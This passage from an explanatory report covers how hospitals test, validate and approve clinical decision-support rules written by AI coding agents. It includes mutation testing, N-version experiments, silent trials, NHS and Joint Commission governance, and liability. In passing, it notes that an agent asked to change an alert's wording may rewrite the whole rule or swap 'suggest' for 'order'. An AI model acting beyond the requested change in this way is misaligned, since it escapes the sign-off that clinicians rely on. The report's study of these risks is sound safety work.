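Many faults occur at a rule's limits, so testers try values just below, at and just above each limit. For metformin, they would test an eGFR of 29, 30 and 31, then a missing result and the text ">60". *A Mobile Clinical Decision Support Tool for Pediatric Cardiovascular Risk-Reduction* describes more than 400 such test cases for single rules, and more than 70 realistic scenarios in which several rules applied.

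People can't write enough test cases by hand when the rules are complicated. *Increasing Complexity in Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support* describes software for managing cancer patients' symptoms. The software's most complex procedure had more than a million possible combinations of inputs. The developers automatically generated hundreds of test patients, concentrating on limits and on several values changing at once, and added ten cases based on real patients.

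Test cases can also come from past harm. The hospital survey run by the Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that rates hospitals, includes a test in which staff enter dangerous orders for simulated patients and see whether the hospital's system warns them. According to *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety*, the orders come from real incidents in which preventable drug reactions caused serious harm or death.

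Testing with awkward cases finds only the faults that somebody thought to look for, so it helps to collect the cases from people who know how their own department records its work, such as dialysis nurses.

### Planting faults to check the tests

A test may pass even if the code is wrong. To check for this, a team can deliberately add an error and run the tests again. If someone changes the limit in the metformin rule from 30 to 35 and every test still passes, no test covers patients with values between the two limits. Programmers call this technique fault seeding, or mutation testing when a tool makes many small changes automatically.

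*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) counts a planted fault as caught if at least one test gives a different output on the altered program than on the original. The mutation score is the number of caught faults divided by the number that a test could have caught, which excludes changes that don't affect the program's behaviour. For example, if the laboratory reports eGFR only in whole numbers, changing "below 30" to "29 or below" still selects the same patients. If a team plants 20 faults, two of which have no effect, and the tests catch 15, the score is 15 out of 18, or 83 percent.

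AI models can help find gaps in a set of tests. Kiele (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, gave a model a correct program with its existing tests and asked for a faulty version that would still pass them. On two sets of programming exercises, 88 and 79 percent of the results were real faults that the existing tests missed and a more thorough set caught. A hospital could turn each of these faults into a new test. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) prefers simple mechanical changes to the code, because they do not depend on the model whose work is being checked.

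A high score on planted faults doesn't guarantee that the tests will find real ones. Research reviewed in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* found that the link between the score and finding real faults weakens sharply after controlling for the number of tests. Faults are also planted by changing existing code. If the agent forgot to check the date of a blood test, there is no check to change, and tests with a perfect score may still miss the omission.

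### Comparing two implementations

A team can also have someone else build the same rule separately, then run both versions on the same patients and investigate every disagreement. The team doesn't need expected results for this, so it can test far more patients than it could judge by hand. AI has made second versions easy to produce, but they are useful only if they make different mistakes from the first.

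In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared programs that 12 models had written for 224 problems. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, and the overlap was greater for unusual inputs. Combining five programs by majority vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Five programs from the same model achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. Varying the programming language or prompt made much less difference than varying the model.

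*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote versions of a missile-defence program. Coding agents wrote the new versions, 48 of which passed an entry test. In a million further cases, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been unrelated. Many versions made the same mistake of computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Versions written by agents from different companies often failed on exactly the same inputs.

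Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 in a million cases for a single version to 131 for a group of three that decided by majority. A hospital that compares versions before release would similarly find some faults but miss those that the versions share. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, so agreement between two agents should reassure a reviewer least on the difficult or ambiguous parts of a guideline.

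### How much a clean run proves

Suppose software handles 1,000 patients without a mistake. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)^1,000. The usual 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent. For n cases without a mistake, the bound is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

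| Cases without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Patients affected in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | about 7% | 7,000 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The first row matters because a large test often contains small groups. If only 40 of the 1,000 patients were on dialysis, a test with no failures still allows a failure rate of about 7 percent among them, even though the overall figure is 0.3 percent.

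The missile-defence experiment supports this caution. All 48 versions had passed 200 random cases without an error, yet 21 failed at least once in the next million. The worst failed 10,469 times, or about 1 percent of the time, which is within the 1.5 percent bound. A program with that failure rate had roughly a one in eight chance of passing the initial 200 cases.

The formula works only for cases that represent the patients the software will meet. Four hundred cases chosen to test the boundaries of the software's rules are excellent for finding faults, but they cannot be used to estimate the failure rate. The cases must also be independent, and a thousand copies of one patient with slightly different ages are not. A random sample can be used to estimate the failure rate, but it can miss rare faults. If the software always mishandles a condition that one patient in 500 has, a random sample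 of 1,000 has about a 13 percent chance of including no such patient.

A team that finds and fixes a failure needs to test the software on new cases before it can claim the 0.3 percent bound. Rerunning the same 1,000 cases is not enough, because the team has adjusted the software to them.

### Running on live data in silence

In silent mode, software runs on live patient data without showing its output to clinicians, so a team can check it first. The Dallas team found the "as needed" orders this way. Silent mode is the only one of these checks that uses the hospital's own data as they arrive, including odd codes and missing values that nobody thought to put in a test.

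Shenvi, Boxwala and colleagues (2026) found in *A Standards‐Based, Cloud‐Hosted CDS System for Gonorrhea Treatment and HIV Screening* that earlier tests cannot fully replace testing with the hospital's real record system. Their software runs outside the hospital and sends advice to its record system. Tests of the logic involved no data transmission, and a substitute record system could format data differently from the real one. The team had to change the software's logic because one hospital record product stored the codes for certain injected drugs in an unexpected way. To test inside the hospital's own system, staff had to create patients by hand. Policy did not allow invented patients on the live system, so the team could not try its awkward cases there.

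Rare problems take a long time to appear in silent mode. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where a model predicted how long children in the heart services would stay. The run covered 1,052 admissions in six months. Even if a clinical rule made no mistakes in a run of that size, we still could not rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent.

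Someone also has to compare the hidden output with what should have happened. If the team looks only at the alerts that fired, it will find false alarms but not the patients the software missed, so it needs to check a sample of patients without alerts too.

Silent mode cannot show how clinicians will react, because they do not see the software's output. *High Time for Pathology AI* lists accuracy, technical reliability and compatibility with the hospital's data among the things silent mode can assess, but not whether the software saves pathologists time. The Mayo Clinic's isolation alert would probably have passed a silent test because its logic was correct, but nurses overrode it in use.

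Silent mode is relatively easy to approve because its hidden output cannot affect care. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that British hospitals trying an AI system for prioritising chest X-rays approved the silent phase as a service evaluation and used the results to choose settings and prepare safety documents. But *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance for silent trials and wide variation in terminology and reporting. A vendor's statement that its product has been through a silent trial therefore means little unless it includes the number of patients, the length of the trial and how the results were checked.

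### A healthcare platform built by coding agents

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, October 2026) describes what happens when a person has to rely almost entirely on such checks. Coding agents wrote a healthcare practice's software platform, which supports note-taking, scheduling and payroll, with background functions such as backups and access control. The platform's operator had no formal training in software engineering and could not have built it alone. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed the operator twice and examined six months of project records.

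The operator approved or revised each plan before an agent carried it out. She delegated most of the technical review to a separate agent, which did not see the conversation that had produced the change, and she tried the result in a private copy of the platform. The agents had no access to live data, and nothing entered the live system without her explicit approval. She also decided which lessons from past mistakes the agents would read at the start of later sessions.

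She did not trust a test "just because it passes", so she had faults recreated to confirm that the tests would fail. Ferris and Bonilla compared the accumulated checks with 84 items from four outside security references that the project had not consulted. The checks covered 69 items (82 percent) and missed 15. That is a respectable result for someone without training, but coverage does not prove that the platform is secure. The references are also public, so the AI models may well have learned from them.

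Several checks gave false reassurance. Backup monitors confirmed that certain steps had taken place but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had produced a result. If 100 checks should run, 10 never do and 88 of the remaining 90 pass, such a report would show 98 percent, although only 88 of the 100 checks had succeeded. In the most disruptive incident, a monitor wrongly classified long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it.

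The operator could judge a screen by using it, but for backups and audits she relied on reports from other software. A clinical alert is like the backups, because a broken alert looks the same as a working one on a day when no patient needs it. A hospital can reduce the problem by counting missing results as failures and, where its policy allows, regularly testing the alert with an invented patient who should trigger it.

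The case involved one operator and one platform, which handled administrative functions rather than treatment decisions. The operator had helped to create the controls under study and may have described them too favourably, although the researchers checked her account against the records. The reviewing agents belonged to the same model family as the builder. The study gives no rate of missed faults and no comparison with a conventional team, so its value lies in showing the specific ways the checks failed.

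### The dispute over radiotherapy software

Medical physicists check the machines and software that hospitals use for radiotherapy, and they disagree about whether AI-written code needs quality assurance of its own. *AI‐coded radiation therapy software requires unique quality assurance* (Witztum, Wang and Wang, 2026) is a debate on the question, published in October. Alon Witztum of the University of California, San Francisco, argued that such code does need its own quality assurance, and Yi Wang of Massachusetts General Hospital argued that it doesn't.

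Witztum mainly argues that AI produces convincing code whose failures are harder to anticipate. He cites an analysis of more than half a million code samples in which about one in five of the software packages that AI models recommended did not exist. Yi Wang replies that AI models learned from human code and reproduce its conventions. He accepts that some studies found more defects in AI-written code, but they examined code that had not been fully tested as a medical device. Faulty design was already the leading cause of software-related device recalls, at 32 percent, and people probably wrote most of that software. Neither has compared the faults that remain after testing, which would settle the matter. A missing package is easy to notice, as Witztum admits. His worry about invented unit conversions is more serious, but he offers no data on how often they occur.

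Witztum warns that an AI model may repeat its own misunderstanding when it tests its code. Yi Wang answers that a human programmer can do the same, and that the established remedy is an independent tester. The experiments with faulty code support both points, but a second AI model is less independent than a second person with different knowledge. Yi Wang also doubts that clinics should hand the review to another AI tool. Witztum treats this as an admission that AI-written code contains errors that automated review will miss, though the same is true of code written by people.

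Yi Wang also points out that AI tools have become common in software development without any visible rise in safety incidents. Witztum replies, convincingly, that a rise could easily have gone unnoticed, because vendors don't have to disclose whether they used AI, nobody labels incidents by whether a person or AI wrote the code, and the tools have been in wide use for only two or three years.

Yi Wang and Witztum disagree much less about responsibility when the software is a commercial product. Wang argues that manufacturers must already test their software and regulators must review it, while clinic physicists cannot see the code or find out how much of it AI wrote. Witztum agrees that the vendor is responsible and says he never asked physicists to audit a vendor's code, but he wants them to add harder cases to the tests they already run, with unexpected dose units, unexpected coordinate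 systems or missing data.

The remaining dispute is mostly about in-house software, which hospitals or their staff build for their own use and do not sell. Witztum objects that no manufacturer or regulator vouches for a physicist's own script. Yi Wang calls this a fair point that deserves a separate policy discussion, but notes that most radiotherapy software is commercial. Until professional societies set standards, he would have clinics test AI-written scripts like any others, by comparing results with known benchmarks, trying edge cases and documenting the process. Witztum would also have them record the model and prompts, check whether the tests were written before the code, and have an independent expert review the output. In practice, the two approaches differ by a few extra checks, which seem worthwhile because the order in which code and tests are written has a measurable effect.

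### A seed inventory in 13 hours

Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York treats tumours with brachytherapy, which involves implanting small radioactive seeds, and staff must account for every seed. *AI‐assisted software development for brachytherapy seed inventory management* (Wang, Beaudry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a physicist there, who had no experience of web development, used Claude Code to build an in-house replacement for an obsolete inventory program. The work took about 13 hours and some 115 prompts. The five staff members who rated both programs gave the new one a median usability score of 95 out of 100, compared with 32.5 for the old one.

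The physicist reviewed each plan in plain language and tried out each feature by hand. There were no automated tests, and no outside engineer reviewed the code. Three colleagues with minimal coding experience then made their own changes, each in under ten minutes. One of them changed the radioactive decay equation with a single prompt and did not need to read the code.

The team judged the change successful but didn't add a permanent test, which would have taken almost no effort. Iodine-125, which some of the seeds contain, loses half its activity in about 59 days. If a later edit gave it the 17-day half-life of palladium-103, which the department also uses, the program would show about 9 percent remaining after 59 days instead of 50. A physicist who can't program can write down the right answer, and the computer can check the program's result against it after every edit.

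Wang and colleagues stress that an inventory carries relatively low risk and that they have no experience with software that calculates doses. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi describe a riskier application, a tool for planning laser eye surgery that ophthalmologists built entirely by prompting, using data from 1,268 eyes.

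## Who signs off inside a hospital

Even after software passes its tests, someone has to decide whether the results are good enough for it to go live. Sign-off is a recorded decision that a version may be used, made by a named person or committee accountable for it. It is often recorded as a single signature or a line in a committee's minutes, but may cover several judgements that no one person is qualified to make.

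### Five judgements behind one signature

Before it approves the potassium rule, a hospital has to settle five things, and different people know the answers:

| Judgement | Who is competent to make it | A question about the potassium rule |
|---|---|---|
| The clinical content is right | Pharmacists and specialists in the condition | Is 3.5 mmol/L the right limit, and is dialysis the only exception? |
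| The code implements the content | A programmer or analyst, preferably not the one who directed the agent | What does `latest_potassium` return if there is no result? |
| The data mean what the code assumes | Laboratory and record-system staff, and the people who enter the data | Which codes does the dialysis unit use for its patients? |
| The software fits the ward's work | The nurses and doctors who will see it | Will the suggestion appear after the doctor has already ordered potassium? |
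| The remaining risk is acceptable | A senior clinician or manager with authority over the service | How many wrong suggestions a year will the hospital accept? |

The judgement about data is the easiest to leave out. The pharmacist assumes `on_dialysis` covers every dialysis patient, the programmer assumes the pharmacist has checked the list of codes, and both sign in good faith although neither has checked it. The amiodarone alert in Boston failed because its drug code no longer matched the data. The Mayo Clinic's isolation alert had sound logic but didn't suit the nurses who received it.

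Judging the risk takes more than technical knowledge. Suppose we estimate from a silent run that the potassium rule will make 400 useful suggestions a year and two dangerous ones. Whether the rule is worth using depends on how many of the 400 low results doctors would have missed without it, and on how likely they are to catch the two dangerous suggestions. The person who decides needs the other four answers first, and needs the power to refuse the rule or pay for more staff to watch it.

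One person can sometimes make two of these judgements. A pharmacist trained in information systems, for example, may be able to assess both the limit and the code. A doctor who builds a calculator alone makes all five judgements in practice, but is usually qualified to judge only the clinical content and perhaps the calculator's fit with the ward.

### Committees that share the work

American hospitals usually have a pharmacy and therapeutics committee of doctors, pharmacists and nurses that decides what drugs the hospital stocks and how staff may use them. Many also have a decision support committee that considers requests for new alerts. These committees are well placed to judge clinical content and how it fits the ward's work, but they generally depend on what analysts tell them about the code and the data.

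Some hospitals have added a separate body to govern AI. Hackensack Meridian Health, which runs 18 hospitals in New Jersey, set up a series of AI governance committees before it brought AI into clinical or business use, according to TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification*. Its chief medical informatics officer, Lauren Koniaris, told Healthcare Dive that the organization weighs every potential AI tool against seven "governance pillars" before the tool reaches a clinical setting.

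The consultancy BENZAIT describes the steps in Biz New Orleans' *BENZAIT Powers Nation's 1st Healthcare AI Certification*. It doesn't name its client, but the details match Hackensack Meridian. Each proposed tool needs an executive sponsor, a case for its value and a link to the health system's strategy. The tool then undergoes a weighted risk assessment across 12 areas. Generative AI has its own review process, as does agentic AI, which can act by itself. BENZAIT sells this kind of work, so it has reason to present it well. A count of the tools that the committees rejected would be more informative than the steps, but none of these accounts gives one.

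BENZAIT helped develop the framework for evaluating tools before purchase. A rule that a staff pharmacist generates in an afternoon has no vendor, isn't purchased, and probably has no executive sponsor. It may not count as AI either, because once the coding agent has finished, the potassium rule is two lines of ordinary code with no model inside. An AI committee could reasonably leave it to the decision-support committee, which might treat it as one more alert and assume that an analyst had built it. Neither committee would then ask whether anyone had read the code, or whether the agent wrote the tests before or after the code.

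The National Academy of Medicine's *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (2025) closes part of this gap. It classes people who use no-code tools to develop AI models as developers, who should assess the impact of what they make and plan how to monitor it. This definition would cover the clinician who directed the pneumothorax project in Aachen, but it might not cover the person who wrote the potassium rule, because the rule isn't an AI model. A hospital could close the rest of the gap by asking on every change request form, whichever committee receives it, whether AI wrote any of the code.

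### England's clinical safety officer

In England, two standards for health software in the National Health Service (NHS) require a clinical safety officer, who has a formal role in judging risk. DCB0129 (version 4.2) applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 (version 3.2) applies to the organisations that deploy and use their systems. Both current versions date from 2018. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration and enough training in clinical risk management.

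The officer's work centres on two documents. The hazard log lists the ways a product could harm a patient, with the possible effects, the controls and a final assessment of each risk. The clinical safety case sets out the argument and evidence that the system is safe to release. One hazard for the potassium rule would be that the software suggests potassium for a patient on peritoneal dialysis, because `on_dialysis` checks only for the haemodialysis code. The possible effect is a dangerous heart rhythm. The controls would be to add the missing code and to test the rule on a patient record that the dialysis unit has entered in its usual way. Some risk would remain, since the unit might introduce another code later.

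A log like this contains only the hazards that someone thought of, so its coverage depends heavily on who attends the workshop where the team compiles it. The officer also isn't required to be able to read code, and for generated software has to rely on evidence from people who can.

The standards divide the work between the manufacturer and the hospital. The manufacturer analyses the product and must tell the hospital about any safety measures it leaves to the hospital, according to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*. The hospital then assesses the risks of using the product in its own setting. For some suppliers' systems, the clinical safety group at NHS England must also issue a "Clinical Authority to Release", according to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*. A hospital whose own staff generate a rule presumably has to do both the manufacturer's analysis and its own. If the same three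 people do both, the hospital loses the second review it would have had with a bought product.

NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health and care bodies must currently "have regard to" the standards, which is weaker than a duty to comply. NHS pages nonetheless often call the standards mandatory. Legal changes that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow standards to bind both these bodies and their IT suppliers. Future revisions will probably use those powers.

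The standards apply to changes as well as new products. DCB0160 covers any "new or modified" system, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical risk management standards*. In a 2024 letter quoted in Digital Health News' *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review*, the minister for patient safety wrote that the requirements continue throughout a system's life, including version upgrades. The standards date from a time when suppliers delivered software in large, infrequent releases, and a full safety case for each of 20 small rule changes a week would be hard to sustain.

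NHS England has been reviewing the standards. The 11 focus groups it held in 2025 wanted to keep clinical risk management mandatory, but found gaps in the standards' coverage of AI and of modern development, in which teams release small changes continuously. They also thought the current compliance checks were insufficient. According to NHS England's questionnaire for the review, the groups were concerned that officers' skills and support vary between organisations. The consultation closed on 11 September 2026, and the 2018 versions apply until a revision appears.

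### The Joint Commission guidance

The United States has no national equivalent of the clinical safety officer. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, which the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published in September 2025, is the closest thing to a common reference. The Joint Commission is the main accreditor of American hospitals, and CHAI brings together healthcare organisations, technology companies and patient groups. Their guidance has seven elements: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training.

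Under the guidance, a hospital should have a formal structure, led by someone with suitable technical expertise, to oversee both bought and in-house AI tools. Its members could come from management, compliance, IT, patient safety, cybersecurity and the relevant clinical departments, along with representatives of the people affected. The board should receive regular updates. Staff should check tools that inform clinical decisions more often than tools that help with paperwork.

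The guidance is deliberately high-level and isn't intended to direct how anyone develops AI tools. It doesn't specify who must approve a particular version of a tool or what that person must have checked. It defines AI tools as applying "predictive, generative, combined methods", so it is unclear whether it covers a fixed rule that AI wrote but that doesn't itself use AI.

In May 2026 CHAI released governance playbooks, which more than 100 healthcare organisations had helped develop, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. On 1 June the Joint Commission (2026) launched a voluntary certification for hospitals and health systems. It covers governance, data management, monitoring, training and efforts to reduce risk and bias, but it does not validate individual tools, so a certified hospital could still release a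 faulty potassium rule. In late July Hackensack Meridian became the first to earn the certification, after a three-week process that built on four years of work.

### Can small hospitals afford it?

The guidance recommends that hospitals validate tools on local data and keep monitoring them. Most American hospitals are small community hospitals, and critics doubt that they can do this. In *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (2026), the legal scholars Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen examined what such recommendations would demand. Glenn Cohen, of Harvard Law School, said in the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* that people at large health systems had told him that properly vetting a complex new algorithm and its implementation can cost $300,000 to $500,000.

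That figure is second-hand, and a two-line rule should cost a tiny fraction of it. For simple rules, a small hospital is more likely to lack people than money for a validation study. It may have no analyst who can read the code and no spare pharmacist to write the test cases. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* reports that several studies of rural hospitals found too little technical infrastructure and too few dedicated staff to validate AI. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, 65 percent of hospitals in one study used predictive models but only 44 percent assessed them for bias, mostly the larger and more profitable ones. Adoption has continued meanwhile, and *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* found that more than eight in ten American hospitals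 used some form of AI in 2025.

*Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026) reports the reply of the Joint Commission's leaders that they designed the certification for small rural clinics as well as major health systems. The fee depends on an organisation's type and size, and the guidance allows hospitals to use their existing safety and quality committees. The reply is less convincing because the first certified organisation was a system of 18 hospitals that, if BENZAIT's account is right, had worked with a consultancy since 2021.

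Cohen would prefer more central evaluation and more sharing, because many hospitals now repeat the same work and don't tell each other what they learn. The Biden administration had planned "assurance labs" to vet algorithms for everyone, but the Trump administration has signalled that it doesn't like this approach.

Sharing would help more with some of the five judgements about pathway rules than with others. A regional centre could decide whether 3.5 is the right limit, read the code and supply test patients, but it could not know how each dialysis unit records its patients or whether the night staff already receive too many alerts. A small hospital would therefore still need one person who knows its data and one who knows its wards, which is far more realistic than a full AI committee. Similarly, regional health boards may help English general practices with parts of the DCB0160 work, but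 each practice remains responsible for using the software safely.

### VIBE-HI: the worst criterion decides

None of these arrangements was designed for code that a clinician has generated. VIBE-HI, the framework that Alqheedan and Alzughaibi proposed in response to what they call comprehension abdication, is. A clinician scores each proposed tool on four criteria: whether it uses identifiable patient data, whether its output informs a treatment decision, whether the clinician can verify the output independently, and whether it affects one person's work or a whole institution. The clinician then sends the tool to a governance committee. The scores place it in one of four tiers:

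| Tier | Typical tool | Who builds it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | A study aid or personal helper without patient data | The clinician | The clinician |
| Yellow | A departmental dashboard or teaching app without patient data | The clinician, with peer review | A departmental owner |
| Orange | A tool that uses patient data or supports clinical work | The clinician, together with software engineers | A named clinical owner and a named engineering owner |
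| Red | Decision support that informs treatment | Engineers, from the clinician's requirements | A named owner, with sign-off by the institution |

Under VIBE-HI, the whole tool gets the highest tier that any single criterion triggers. For example, a dose calculator into which one doctor types the numbers is Green on two criteria, because it stores no patient data and has one user. It informs treatment, which makes it at least Orange, and if the doctor follows the answer without checking, that makes it Red. If Green counted as 1 and Red as 4, the average would be 2.25, or roughly Yellow, but under VIBE-HI the calculator is Red. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi chose this rule because they think too little control over a clinical tool is worse than too much.

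The potassium rule reads patients' records, which makes it at least Orange, and it informs treatment, which makes it Orange or Red. Its effect on the whole hospital would alone make it Yellow or higher. The choice between Orange and Red therefore depends on verification, where the framework is hard to apply. A doctor who sees the suggestion can verify it by looking up the date of the result and checking whether the patient is on dialysis. At three in the morning, the same doctor may accept it without checking, and an output that clinicians act on unverified belongs in Red. Many alerts fit both descriptions. The framework's list of examples doesn't resolve this, because it puts decision support that informs treatment in Red without mentioning verification.

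In Orange, the pharmacist could build the rule with an engineer, and the two would own it jointly. In Red, the pharmacist would only write the requirements, and engineers would write the code and have to be able to explain all of it. Even then, engineers who don't know how the unit records its patients would miss the dialysis fault.

Almost every rule in a health record uses patient data and informs care, so nearly all decision support falls in the top two tiers of VIBE-HI. The tiers therefore distinguish clinical tools from teaching aids better than they distinguish one alert from another. A rule that suggests potassium could fall in the same tier as one that sets a chemotherapy dose.

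VIBE-HI is also untested. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi applied it to four cases, one of them hypothetical, and assigned the tiers themselves. Nobody has measured whether two people scoring the same tool would put it in the same tier, or whether hospitals that use the framework have fewer accidents. Its most useful part may be the simplest, a register of each tool's purpose, tier, owner and next review date. A hospital could start one without agreeing on the tiers.

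The American Medical Association has proposed a broader framework for AI systems in clinical settings. According to Knight's summary in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, a system's authority should depend on evidence, defined conditions of use and clear accountability. An approval of the potassium rule along these lines would name the tests the rule passed, the wards and patients it covers, and the person who answers for it. If the hospital had tested the rule only on adults, the approval would not extend to the children's ward.

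### Which change needs whose approval?

A hospital can't convene every expert for every edit. The table below shows how the approvals might differ for four changes to the potassium rule. Much of the table is inference, because no published scheme covers all four.

| Change | Example | Approval needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Potassium replacement" becomes "Consider potassium replacement" | The clinical owner compares the text with the logic | Inference |
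| Threshold | 3.5 becomes 3.3 mmol/L | The drug committee approves the number, an analyst reruns the tests around the limit, and the safety officer updates the hazard log | Risk management for a modified system: NHS Digital. Division of the work: inference |
| New drug | The rule can suggest a new potassium product | A pharmacist approves the drug, and record-system staff confirm its codes | Risk management for a modified system: NHS Digital. Division of the work: inference |
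| Removal of a human step | The software orders potassium itself | Experts make all five judgements afresh, engineers write the code, and the institution signs off | Engineers and institutional sign-off: Alqheedan and Alzughaibi. Separate review for AI agents that act alone: Biz New Orleans. Five fresh judgements: inference |

The size of an edit is a poor guide to the approval it needs. An agent might remove the human step just by replacing the word `suggest` with `order`. Changing an alert's wording can also do harm if the text no longer matches the alert's logic.

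When an agent makes a change, the request doesn't reliably show what changed. A pharmacist may ask for new wording, and the agent may rewrite the entire rule. The hospital should classify a change by comparing the old and new versions, including their results on the same test patients. If a "wording" change alters even one of the software's suggestions, it needs more than the clinical owner's approval.

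### When sign-off becomes a ceremony

Suppose a committee meets for one hour a month and has 12 changes on its agenda. It has five minutes for each change, or one minute for each of the five judgements. If coding agents double the number of changes, it has 30 seconds for each judgement. The meeting record will look the same in both cases, with a list of changes and the word "approved".

Abulibdeh and colleagues argued in *Who's really in the loop?* (The Lancet, 2026) that human oversight of medical AI generally provides symbolic reassurance more than real protection. Their reasons are that AI can spread existing inequities on a large scale, that a single reviewer assumed to be neutral will miss harms to patients who face several disadvantages at once, and that clinicians work under constraints that leave no room to question an algorithm's output. Their remedies include governance by the affected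 communities, with the power to suspend a harmful system.

Their argument is theoretical and mainly concerns clinicians who see one output after another during care. Someone who approves a rule decides once for thousands of patients and can spend an afternoon on it if the hospital allows the time. But the second reason applies directly to release decisions, because reviewers with similar backgrounds tend to miss the same faults.

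An incident in London shows that a review can fail even when the reviewer notices the error. In *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune that a healthy man in his twenties was invited to a diabetic eye screening. Annie, an AI tool made by Anima Health, had produced a summary for his record at his general practice. He had been to hospital with tonsillitis, but the summary described type 2 diabetes and chest pain from probable heart disease, listed drugs with doses, and gave the source as a "Health Hospital" in "Health City".

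The practice's procedure required a person to check every document. According to Matthew Noble, an NHS representative, the staff member who checked this one spotted the mistake and began to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. Nobody noticed the saved error until a nurse questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test. Noble called it a one-off case of human error. Another NHS employee told Fortune that such errors are fairly inevitable if an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

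Both explanations may be true, but only the second suggests a remedy other than asking people to concentrate. The reviewer was competent and noticed the fault, but the software made it as easy to file the wrong version as the right one. Such errors are probably not rare. Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog, has since warned that AI tools for transcribing consultations get drug names and diagnoses wrong and that patients are often the ones who notice, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. One patient was told they had nerve damage because a tool had dropped the word "null" from a test result.

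A hospital could make the same mistake with code. A pharmacist might find the dialysis fault and the agent might correct it, but a tired analyst could then move the earlier version into the live system. Some of the malfunctions that Wright and colleagues collected arose during such moves. A hospital can prevent this by tying the signature to one exact version. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one character. If the approval records the hash and the live system rejects any file with a different one, nobody can release the wrong version by accident. The drug lists and settings that the rule uses need the same protection.

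Such records also help when something goes wrong months later. Knight, writing for a company that serves health insurers, compares signatures at the end of a long review queue to an autopen, a machine that copies a person's signature. She argues that an organisation must be able to recreate the exact data and rules behind a past decision. Few hospitals seem able to do this, since only 22 percent of the 650 hospital leaders in a 2025 survey cited by Alqheedan and Alzughaibi were confident they could produce a complete audit trail for their AI within 30 days.

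Others question whether the human adds anything. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) cites studies in which AI alone did better on complex medical reasoning than people who had access to the same AI. If that held for reviewing rules, a pharmacist's changes might make the rules worse on average. The article concedes that these studies do not reflect the breadth of clinical practice. They tested reasoning about cases whose descriptions already contained the facts. The dialysis fault lies in a fact that nobody has written down for the AI, so someone has to ask the unit. An AI reviewer might well raise the question, and a hospital should use one if it does, but the hospital would still need a person who can get the answer and refuse the release.

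### Liability for a fault the signatory could not have found

Suppose the potassium rule goes live with the dialysis fault and harms a patient. The pharmacist who signed it had no way of knowing about the second code. There is no well-known court ruling on a case like this, so legal responsibility has to be worked out from general principles.

In England and the United States, negligence broadly depends on whether someone took reasonable care, judged by what a competent person in the same position would have done. A pharmacist who signed only for the clinical content probably met that standard. If the form said the software was safe for all patients, a patient's lawyer could ask why the pharmacist signed for something they could not assess. Signing such a broad statement can therefore expose the signatory to more blame without making the software safer.

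A claim against the hospital would be more likely to succeed. Employers are usually liable for their employees' negligence, and the hospital may also be at fault for releasing the rule without consulting the dialysis unit. Someone could have found the error with one phone call, though the pharmacist had no reason to make it.

The doctor who accepted the suggestion is in a more awkward position. The rule was supposed to exclude dialysis patients, so seeing the suggestion implied that the software had checked. Afterwards, it will look as if the doctor should have read the chart. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue that relying on the clinician shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. In their example, an AI tool flags a thyroid nodule that the doctor believes is harmless. If the doctor follows the tool, the patient may have an unnecessary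 biopsy, and if the doctor overrides it and the tool was right, the patient may come to harm.

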